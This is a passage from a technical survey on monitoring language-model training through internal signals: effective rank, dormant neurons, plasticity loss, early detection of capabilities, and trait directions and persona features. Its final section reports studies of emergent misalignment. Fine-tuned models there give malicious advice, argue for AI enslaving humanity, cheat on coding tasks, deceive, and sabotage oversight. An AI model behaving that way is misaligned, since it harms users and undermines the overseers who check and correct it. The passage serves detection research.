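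A neuron that is usually silent is not dead. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 93% of MLP outputs in Nemotron-H-8B are zero in a typical batch. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) used a mild penalty on activity to raise the share of zeros above 99% with negligible loss of benchmark performance. These figures are averages over neurons and tokens, and a neuron that is silent on 99% of tokens can still contribute to the model's output on the rest.

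Sparse autoencoders also have dead units, which are dictionary entries that never become active. These mostly reflect how well the autoencoder trained. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that about 20% of entries are usually dead in a standard autoencoder with roughly 4,000 entries. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), an autoencoder for Gemini text embeddings had about 2,713 dead entries out of 9,216, and adding a loss term cut that to 38 on the same embeddings. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts an entry as dead only after 10 to 50 million tokens without activity. A monitoring report should list dead entries separately from dead neurons, because only the neurons belong to the model in training.

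### Effective rank

Representations collapse when activations that used to vary in many directions come to vary in only a few. To measure this, an engineer runs a fixed set of texts through the model and stacks the activations from one layer into a matrix, one row per token. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on give the extent of the data along its independent directions. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of their shares:

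p_i = σ_i / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

effective rank = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …))

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. For singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28, and the effective rank is about 3.6. For 9.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.17 and the effective rank is about 1.2. Both matrices have an ordinary rank of 4, so the ordinary rank doesn't distinguish them.

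This version is often called RankMe, but many programs use that name or a similar one for a different number. They subtract the average activation, form the covariance matrix and use its eigenvalues, which are proportional to the squares of the centred data's singular values. Squaring gives the largest direction more weight, so if the two examples describe centred data, the results drop from 3.6 to 2.9 and from 1.2 to 1.003.

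*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) measured a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a healthy released model whose activations have 1,024 entries. The singular-value version gave about 120, while the eigenvalue version gave 1.06 because a single direction with very large activations held 99.5% of the variance. At 1.06, the eigenvalue version has almost no room to fall, so it can't be used to detect a collapse. Rescaling every token's activation to the same length before measuring raised the eigenvalue version to 309.

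### Rank falls during healthy training

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the eigenvalue version of the rank across checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They used the last layer's activation at the final token of each of 15,000 web texts. The rank dropped quickly while the learning rate was still warming up, and early checkpoints produced repetitive text that ignored its context. The rank then grew two- to threefold as the models learned which short word sequences are common. After that it fell again, while the loss kept improving.

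Much of the useful learning happened during this later fall, including most of the accuracy gain on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the correlation between accuracy and effective rank ranged from −0.6 to −0.9 across the six models that Li and colleagues tested. An alarm triggered by falling rank would have gone off during some of the most productive training.

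They reproduced the pattern in a simplified linear model, which suggests an explanation. Training first separates the common tokens and spreads the activations out. Rare tokens come later, and because the vocabulary is far larger than the number of dimensions, the model has to fit them into directions already in use. The strongest directions grow fastest, so the variance concentrates again. The late fall did not occur when every token was equally common or when there were enough dimensions for all of them.

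The weaker directions still carry information after the rank has fallen. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions of OLMo-2 7B, its SciQ accuracy fell from 97% to 16%. Removing only those ten left accuracy at 97%.

Whether effective rank rises or falls also depends on the stage of post-training. In Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, it rose throughout supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, then fell throughout reinforcement learning. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better than before on a set of competition mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each, but worse with 256. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that its solutions had become less varied. A falling rank is therefore expected during reinforcement learning, but it is a good reason to check how varied the model's answers are.

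The rank of the weights is a poor substitute for the rank of the activations. According to *GRRR* (2026), supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning leave the singular values of the weight matrices almost unchanged, even when the resulting models behave differently. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined the matrix that turns the last activation into token scores. Models usually had a lower loss when this matrix had a higher effective rank, but the relationship varied so much that the loss itself was a better predictor of performance on unfamiliar text.

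### Rank can move either way when a model is damaged

Sometimes a fall in effective rank does mean damage. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model on time series. Its effective rank on ordinary text fell from about 165 to 25 as its predictions of that text got worse. On the time series, the rank fell only moderately, and it rose in the middle layers. A team that measured rank only on the new data would have missed most of the forgetting.

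Wang found the opposite case when fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on just eight repeated examples. The loss on held-out text ended up 75% higher than in a healthy run, yet the singular-value rank rose from 813 to 878 and the eigenvalue rank from 175 to 329. Under the usual interpretation of rank, the worst model had the richest representations. A learning rate 15 times too high also damaged the model. In those experiments, the rank fell in all three runs when Wang subtracted the average activation first, but rose in two of the three when Wang did not.

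Wang then tested whether such measurements give early warning. Wang branched each of three healthy runs into three damaged versions and set an alarm to go off when any of five geometric measures moved unusually in either direction. The alarm caught all nine damaged branches within 10 to 60 steps, but the loss on a fixed set of held-out text was at least as fast in eight of them, and in the ninth the alarm led by only 10 steps. The alarm also went off falsely in all three healthy branches that Wang had kept out of its calibration. The test used one small model, and because the held-out text never changed, its loss had so little noise that even a slight rise crossed the threshold, including where the damage built up gradually. Even so, this is the most direct test of effective rank as a warning, and the rank helped identify the kind of damage but did not reveal it sooner.

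Subtracting the average can also hide a problem. *ECHO* (2026) describes a Llama-2-7B model trained to rank candidate answers. The model put the best answer first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but when it wrote text, it repeated a single meaningless token. The same training caused a collapse in 14 of 17 base models. The study attributes the collapse to an offset shared by the hidden activations, which subtracting the average would remove.

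### Loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new material. It differs from forgetting, in which the network loses what it already knew. It matters to developers because a pretrained model still has several stages of training to go through, and its loss on the current data may not show that it will learn poorly in the next stage.

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Sokar and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and found that the share of dormant neurons rose throughout training. They suspected that the cause was the training targets, which keep changing because the agent computes them from its own changing estimates. To test this, they trained an image classifier. The dormant share fell when the labels were fixed, but when they reshuffled the labels periodically, it jumped at each shuffle. A game-playing network with many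 dormant neurons was later worse at learning a fixed task than a freshly initialised one. Resetting the dormant neurons during training improved the agents' scores.

Dormancy is an unreliable measure of the problem. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) reports runs on a simulated running robot in which training did not diverge even though about three quarters of the units were dormant. *SingularClip* (2026) points to a different mechanism, weight growth. An update of the same size changes larger weights proportionally less, so the network learns more slowly even if every neuron is active. According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause remains unknown.

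The most thorough test of plasticity loss in language models so far is *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026). They trained eight GPT-style models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters, on eight languages in rotation, at 5 billion tokens per language. After each full rotation, they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded it. Training on other languages helped the larger models at first, but every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. For the 83-million-parameter model, the decline began after the seventh rotation. Three smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages, so plasticity loss does not require abrupt changes in the data.

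The onset came later in larger models and roughly followed a power law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline, and P is the number of parameters outside the embedding table. The formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this fits earlier work by Springer and others, in which 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent effect. For a model the size of Olmo 3 32B, the formula predicts a decline after about 32 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as Olmo 3 32B was pretrained on. This estimate is only rough, because a model that size is 100 times larger than any Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained.

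No internal measurement tracked the loss of plasticity in all the models. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the neurons in one layer became dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model, which lost more plasticity, had no increase in dormant neurons after the fifth rotation. The size of the weights and the share of attention heads with very diffuse or very concentrated attention didn't track the loss consistently either.

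Some signs of the problem also appear in post-training. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) reports that dormant neurons accumulated steadily in two 3-billion-parameter models during preference tuning. Overall, researchers have shown loss of plasticity directly in small language models and found indirect evidence of it at around 1 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the largest current models are affected.

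### What to log, and what deserves a look

A team should record the loss on its fixed texts next to the internal measurements. It can use its judgement about how often to measure, within some limits set by the sample sizes above.

| Measurement | How to take it | When | Patterns that deserve a look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead and dormant neurons, by layer | each neuron's average and largest absolute output over 10 to 20 million tokens | every checkpoint, and more often in the first few thousand steps | one layer pulling away from its neighbours; a count still rising long after warm-up |
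| Effective rank at several layers | singular values with and without subtracting the average, from at least 10,000 samples | every checkpoint, and before and after each stage | a move in either direction that a smaller run with the same recipe did not make |
| Length of the average activation | the same pass through the model | with the effective rank | sudden growth, especially during preference tuning |
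| Size of the weights, by layer | directly from the weights | every few hundred steps | steady growth at a constant learning rate |

In post-training, an average over all tokens can hide a change that affects only some of them. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends separate measurements for the prompt, the early and late parts of the reply, the written reasoning, and refusals.

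A rank that rises while held-out loss gets worse suggests the model is overfitting to repeated data, so the team should look for duplicates. If the rank falls on older kinds of text but not on the new data, the model may be forgetting, and the team can test the older skills directly. If only the rank has changed, it is worth recomputing it with each token's activation rescaled before changing the run.

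To check plasticity, a team has to test directly how well the model learns from new data. It can train copies of a few widely spaced checkpoints on the same small set of unfamiliar data and compare how fast the loss falls. If a later checkpoint learns more slowly, the team has reason to also try starting the next training stage from an earlier one.

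## Detecting new capabilities from internal signals

Effective rank measures how many directions a model's activations use, but it doesn't show what the model has learned to do. To detect a new capability, researchers look for an internal structure or measurement specific to that capability and compare when it changes with when the model's scores change. The signal can serve as an early warning only if it changes before the scores do and researchers could have chosen it before training began.

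### Induction heads

Language models usually predict a token late in a passage better than one near the start, because they have more text to go on. Researchers call this in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers over the course of training and measured in-context learning as the gap between the average loss on the 50th token and on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The gap was under 0.15 before this window and about 0.4 after it, where it stayed for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

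Induction heads formed in the same window. These are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text: if B followed A before and A comes up again, the head makes B more likely. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the token after it.
2. The induction head finds an earlier token that carries information about the current one, attends to it, and raises its probability as the next token.

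As a side effect, the models became worse at some individual predictions, such as the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage that had already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice, because they now assigned more probability to "Dursley" after "Mrs".

To find induction heads, Olsson and colleagues gave the models a repeated sequence of random tokens. They measured how much attention each head paid to the tokens that had followed the current one in earlier repetitions. This is the head's prefix-matching score. Because the tokens are random, a high score can't come from a memorised phrase.

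The scores rose together with in-context learning, so they gave no lead time. Anyone watching the loss curve could also have seen a small bump in the same window. The large models had only 15 checkpoints, too few to reveal a short lead. The team did know what to look for, because they had already found induction heads in small two-layer models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that in a small network that had to pick the right label from its context, induction heads also emerged just as the loss suddenly dropped to near zero.

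The link between induction heads and in-context learning is causal, at least in small models. One-layer models can't form induction heads and never acquired much in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each token's key could include part of the previous token's key, one-layer models did acquire it, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. For the largest models, the evidence is only correlational.

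### A forecast from the previous-token head

An induction head depends on a previous-token head, so the previous-token head might form first and give warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this by training 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language. Howe counted induction as having arrived once a model predicted repeated text better by at least 2 nats of loss (a factor of about 7 in probability) at two evaluations in a row. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed.

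The alarm went off when a head in the first layer reached a previous-token score of 0.10. This happened a median of 975 steps before the model acquired induction, or about 15% of the training time up to that point, and models with an early alarm also acquired induction early. An alarm based on the training loss was equally good at predicting the order in which models acquired induction, but its median lead was only 50 steps, even with its threshold chosen in hindsight.

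Howe also measured false alarms, which most work on emerging capabilities leaves out. Measuring them requires runs in which the capability never appears, and Howe produced 15 by removing all repetition from the training data or by using a single-layer model. Howe then tested the rule on new set-ups without changing it.

| Test | Forecast interval contained the actual step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
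| Unseen seeds, original set-up | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition in the data | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The rule failed in a test that Howe designed to break it. In a language where knowing the previous token was useful in itself, previous-token heads formed whether or not induction could follow, and the alarm went off in all 10 runs where induction was impossible. Also requiring the first signs of copying in the model's output at the same evaluation removed all 10 false alarms, but it made the alarm partly behavioural.

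The 975-step lead also varied. Halving the learning rate more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the alarm came fairly consistently at around 84% of the time to induction, so Howe replaced the fixed interval with a proportional one and predicted induction at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 5,000, that is between steps 5,550 and 6,800. Induction fell within the predicted interval in all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before.

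Published checkpoints of larger models show the same order. In the Pythia models that Howe examined, the previous-token score had reached 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, when there was almost no sign of induction. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, induction was strong. This is the best example in this section of a signal with real lead time and a known false alarm rate. It depended on knowing in detail how the capability works, and Howe tested it on one simple capability in small models.

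### Progress measures for grokking

Some small networks memorise their training examples quickly but learn the general rule only much later, a pattern called grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies it in a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113. The model was trained on 30% of all possible pairs and soon got all of these right. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), when it rose to nearly 100%.

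Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm in the finished network. The network turns each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies, combines them with the trigonometric identities for sums, and gives each candidate answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = α₁ cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + α₂ cos(w₂(a + b − c)) + …

where each w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the α's are learned weights. This network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 20 the correct answer is 7, since 120 − 113 = 7. At c = 7, a + b − c is 113, so every cosine equals 1, and with equal weights of 1 the score is 5. At c = 8 the cosines partly cancel and the score is about −2.

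Knowing the five frequencies, they could go back through training and measure how far the algorithm had developed. They used two progress measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the model's output. It falls as the algorithm becomes able to solve the task alone.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. It rises as the model comes to depend on the algorithm instead of on memorised answers.

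The model only memorised its training data until epoch 1,400. From then until epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped only after epoch 9,400, as weight decay, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero, removed the memorised solution. The internal measures began to move about 8,000 epochs before the test loss.

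That lead is much larger than the one for induction, but a developer could not have used it. The measures need frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in the finished network, and the researchers note that the measures do not predict when the jump will come. The delay also depends on scarce data. With enough training pairs, the training and test losses fell together. Pretraining data for large models is far more varied, so a long hidden phase like this one may be less common in them.

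Some signals can be measured without knowing which algorithm the model is learning. For example, the total size of the weights falls while the algorithm forms. Howe tested several such signals on 466 grokking runs, some on modular arithmetic and some on small image classifiers. For the image classifiers, an alarm that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new seeds. When Howe changed the training method in ways that held the size of the weights fixed, an alarm based on that size gave no warning, and the combined alarm also failed. On modular arithmetic, no alarm could keep the false alarm rate to 5% once the test included runs where the right internal structure had formed but the capability was blocked. Those runs showed stronger signs of progress than the successful runs did before their jump.

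### Effective rank before hard tasks

Effective rank can also be measured without a theory of the task. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six small transformers on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and measured effective rank separately on examples of each task. On hard tasks, accuracy rose only after the rank had collapsed and recovered. On easy tasks, accuracy rose during the collapse, so there was no advance warning. In Pythia-2.8B, the rank signal for a logical deduction task came about 49,000 steps before the model learned the task, though that test had only 26 prompts.

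Billa reports that the collapse preceded every hard task at every model size. But in the small transformers, the collapse came within about the first 1,000 steps for all eight tasks, so it would precede any task that takes thousands of steps to learn. The smallest model also went through the collapse on multiplication but never got half of its products of two-digit numbers right. Even if the signal precedes every capability that appears, we can't tell much about how often it gives false alarms without runs in which the capability never appears.

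The same experiments suggest a simpler alternative to internal inspection, which is to track the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This probability passed its halfway mark 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. Because it can be read from the model's output, an internal signal should have to outperform it.

### Probes that predict benchmark scores

A team can train a probe to predict the benchmark score itself, without looking for the mechanism behind a capability. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) did this with published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*. For each training question, they had the model write eight answers and used the share that were correct as the label. They then trained the probe to predict this share from the model's activations on the question alone.

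Their best probe is itself a small transformer. Each of its layers takes in the activations from a layer of the large model:

Z_k = layer_k(Z_(k−1) + W_k H_k)

Here H_k is the large model's activation, W_k is a learned matrix that shrinks it to the probe's width, and Z_k is the probe's own activation. A final sigmoid turns the last Z into a predicted chance of success. On six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code, the probe separated questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong with an average AUROC of 0.789, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions from the loss on each question reached 0.580, and a linear probe reached 0.581. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.67 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, to 0.92 on HumanEval, for which the test used only 64 programming problems.

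Evaluating a pretraining checkpoint took 0.05 hours with the probe and 0.78 hours with written answers. The speedup was much larger for the reasoning version of the model, about 232 times, because its answers are long. Preparing the probe for the pretrained model took 8.4 hours, so the probe saves time overall after about 12 checkpoints. A probe trained at step 200,000 also worked on later checkpoints, with an average AUROC of 0.75 at the end of pretraining.

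The probe is designed to predict the benchmark score at the same checkpoint, so it gives earlier warning only by saving evaluation time. At the pace of Olmo 3 32B's pretraining, 44 minutes is about 500 steps. Most of the accuracy figures compare questions at a single checkpoint, so they do not measure how reliably the probe would detect a sudden improvement from one checkpoint to the next.

The larger limitation for detecting new capabilities is that the probe needs examples of success. If the model fails every problem of a certain kind, all the labels are zero and the probe has nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues knew which capabilities they wanted to measure and had a benchmark for each, so their method reduces the resources needed for known tests but does not replace a missing test.

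### Following features with a crosscoder

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers do not have to name a capability in advance, but two autoencoders trained on different checkpoints produce different dictionaries. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once, with a single dictionary for all of them. For two checkpoints it computes

c = ReLU(M₁x₁ + M₂x₂ + b)

x̂₁ = D₁c + b₁ and x̂₂ = D₂c + b₂

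where x₁ and x₂ are the activations of the two checkpoints on the same token. Both reconstructions use the same feature amounts c, but each checkpoint has its own decoder matrix D, whose columns are the features' directions at that checkpoint. The training loss charges for the length of these directions, so if a checkpoint doesn't use a feature, the feature's direction there shrinks towards zero. The relative decoder norm compares the lengths:

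r = length at checkpoint 2 / (length at checkpoint 1 + length at checkpoint 2)

A feature with lengths 0.1 and 0.9 has r = 0.9, so it belongs mainly to the later checkpoint. A value near 0.5 means the checkpoints share the feature.

This number shows whether a feature is present, but not whether the model uses it for a given task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore estimated how much setting the feature to zero at each checkpoint would change the model's preference for the correct answer. They then converted the effect sizes into shares that add up to 1. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

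One feature in Pythia-1B responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Its total effect on agreement across three checkpoints was split into shares of 0.02 after 1 billion tokens, 0.68 after 4 billion and 0.30 after 286 billion. The model's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion. The feature therefore became important towards the end of this rise, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether this happened before or after the last improvements.

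Other features changed when accuracy did not. One that responds to prepositions had a share of 0.99 at 286 billion tokens, long after accuracy had levelled off. A developer who treated every newly important feature as a new capability would get false alarms from changes like this.

Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints partly by looking for jumps in accuracy, so their study could not have given early warning. They knew which task interested them but not which features they would find, and they labelled the features by hand afterwards. A crosscoder can help explain what changed between two checkpoints, but to use it as an alarm, a team would have to train one repeatedly during the run and decide which new features matter.

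### Steerability can come after the behaviour

Researchers can also test whether an internal direction controls the model's output by adding it to the activations while the model writes and seeing whether the text changes. This is called steering. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model, after briefly fine-tuning each checkpoint on conversations so that it could reply to prompts.

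To find a direction for anger, the researchers compared activations on short scenes that evoke anger with activations on scenes that evoke other emotions, and took the main direction of the differences. They multiplied this direction by 40 and added it to the activations in ten of the upper layers. ChatGPT then rated how angry the replies were. Steering had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, and a strong effect soon after. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and less clearly.

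The model could express anger before it became steerable, so this signal lagged behind the behaviour. The researchers had chosen the six emotions in advance. The anger direction matched the activations poorly before 48% of training and closely in the upper layers after 68%.

The abruptness may partly come from the method. The steering strength was tuned on the finished chat model and then applied unchanged to every checkpoint, but a different strength might have worked earlier. ChatGPT also rated every reply against one from the steered final model, which counted as 10 out of 10.

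Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found the Pythia models even harder to steer. Xun fitted a probe to read the correct answer to simple tasks, then added the probe's direction to the activations at one layer. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, this had no more effect than adding a random direction. The intervention was much weaker than the one She and colleagues used, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. In both studies, though, failure to steer a model towards a behaviour did not show that the model was incapable of it.

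### Why a feature for a topic does not show skill

A feature gets its label from the texts that activate it. If an autoencoder finds a feature for lock-picking, this shows that the model can recognize text about lock-picking. That can help it predict words such as "tension wrench" long before it can correctly explain how to open a particular lock. The feature may also be active when the model refuses to help or gives bad instructions.

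Even when a probe can read the correct answer from a model's activations, the model may be unable to give it. In Xun's experiments, probes read the answer almost perfectly by step 1,000 in every model, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The 12-billion-parameter model's own output started close to chance, and its AUROC passed 0.9 only at the final checkpoint, step 143,000. Billa found that linear probes could extract correct answers before small transformers could produce them. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) describes a model that had an internal signal for the content of two-step questions when it answered only 2.5% of new ones correctly.

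Readings like these come too early to be much use as warnings. If a probe succeeds at the first checkpoint for every task, its success doesn't distinguish the skills a model will soon have from those it may never acquire. Some of the skill may also come from the probe rather than the model.

Testing what a component does gives better evidence. The prefix-matching score measures whether a head carries out a specific operation on random text, and removing the head shows whether the model needs it. A similar test for a topic feature would check whether suppressing it makes the model worse at solving problems in that field. The most direct response to a worrying new feature is still to test the model for the skill itself.

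### Dangerous capabilities

Researchers have mostly studied harmless abilities such as copying, modular addition and grammar. There appears to be no public report of a developer discovering a dangerous capability, such as help with biological weapons, from internal signals before its evaluations revealed it. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

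Howe identifies two main obstacles. Most capabilities that worry developers have no known precursor like the previous-token head. Developers also can't measure false alarms, because they have only one large run and no matching run in which the capability was blocked. Howe suggests creating such matching runs by removing the data a capability depends on. They should include runs where the suspected precursor is useful for some other reason, since those were the runs on which Howe's first alarm failed.

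## Tracking changes of character across fine-tuning checkpoints

Fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and the change can extend far beyond the subject of the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then answered questions unrelated to code with malicious advice and arguments that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is hard to detect from the training loss, which is computed only on the answers in the training set.

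Emergent misalignment is a useful test case for monitoring a model's character through its internals. Researchers can produce it by training one model on a bad dataset and train a matching model on a good one, which lets them count both missed cases and false alarms.

### How researchers measure emergent misalignment

In the usual test, the model answers open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another model grades the replies. In the most common version, the grader scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. A coherent reply with an alignment score below 30 counts as misaligned. The coherence score keeps a model that has broken down from being counted as malicious.

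Training on insecure code is one of many causes of misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every dataset caused misalignment. After training on bad car advice, the model listed robbing a bank first when asked for ways to make money quickly. Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment in the reasoning model o3-mini when the grader rewarded wrong answers.

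Models differ a lot in how easily this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four much smaller open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on harmful advice and found misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. A misalignment rate therefore means little without the dataset, the model and the training set-up, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for the effect, points out.

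### Building a trait direction

A trait direction is the difference between two average activations. To build one and use it for monitoring, a researcher does the following:

1. Average the activations at one layer on responses that show the trait, which gives h̄₊, and on responses that do not, which gives h̄₋.
2. Subtract, and scale the result to length 1: d = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖.
3. At each checkpoint k, run a fixed set of neutral prompts, average the activations to get h̄_k, and project this average onto the direction: s_k = h̄_k · d.
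4. Subtract the reading from before fine-tuning. The drift is s_k − s₀.

Suppose activations have three entries, with h̄₊ = (3, 1, 2) and h̄₋ = (1, 1, 0.5). The difference is (2, 0, 1.5), which has length 2.5, so d = (0.8, 0, 0.6). Before fine-tuning, the average activation on the neutral prompts is (1.5, 2, 1), so s₀ = 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. After 100 steps, the average is (2.5, 2, 1.5), so the score is 2.0 + 0.9 = 2.9 and the drift is 1.1. A checkpoint with an average of (1.5, 5, 1) is almost three times as far from the starting average as the 100-step checkpoint, but its drift is zero because the change is perpendicular to d.

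Like a probe, the direction can pick up something that only correlates with the trait. If the dishonest responses used to find the direction are also more flamboyant, a model that becomes more flamboyant but no less honest will seem to drift towards dishonesty.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor, predict and limit changes of character during fine-tuning. They build each vector from the model's own replies. For an "evil" vector, the model writes pairs of evil and helpful replies, and a filter removes pairs that are incoherent or do not show the intended contrast.

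In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evil vector in four open models and tested it as an alarm. It missed only 3.7% of the checkpoints at which the model was misaligned, but it also flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. Other ways of turning the reading into an alarm cut the false alarms to 8.4% but missed around 15% of the misaligned checkpoints. The researchers were proposing a rival method, though they used the original prompts and filter. Their results suggest that movement towards "evil" is a sensitive but, on its own, not very specific sign of harmful training.

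*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, found that the standard procedure could not extract directions for some traits. Such a direction could be recovered by building it in a related fine-tuned model and transferring it.

### OpenAI's persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for features that changed during fine-tuning, without choosing a trait in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer and compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment. They took 1,000 candidates from the features whose activity rose most, then steered the model with each one to see whether its replies became misaligned.

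Ten features had the strongest effect. The most important, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the ones who would give such answers. Those characters also behave badly in other situations.

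The next experiment varied the proportion of good and bad answers, always with 6,000 examples in total. When 5% of the answers were bad, the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially for both insecure code and subtly wrong health advice, while the misalignment score from the behavioural test was still zero. The score rose above zero at 25% bad answers for health and at 75% for code.

Each data point in this experiment is a separate, finished fine-tune, so the result shows that the feature responds to a smaller share of bad data than the test does, but not that it would rise earlier within a single run. It is also unclear whether the feature's activity at 5% bad data was a useful warning of misbehaviour too rare for the test to detect, or would have been a false alarm about a harmless model. Another result supports the first explanation. The feature was also more active in a model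 trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the comparison on their four open models. As a reference they used a model fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, so that changes due to the field would cancel out. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation rose again, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. But most of the 200 features that shifted furthest in either direction were unrelated to alignment. Vetter and colleagues selected about 30 candidates per model by reading the labels, and only 20% of these caused misalignment when strengthened. The size of a feature's shift did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour. An alarm based on the largest shifts alone would therefore mostly flag irrelevant features.

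### Monitoring seven traits at once

Nghiem and colleagues tested trait directions as an alarm for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that call for it and five that call for its opposite, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the model would reply, which gave 150 activations for the trait and 150 for its opposite.

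They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Every 10 steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded its drift along the seven directions. For each model, they fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on four datasets to predict the misalignment rate from these seven numbers. The alarm went off when the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

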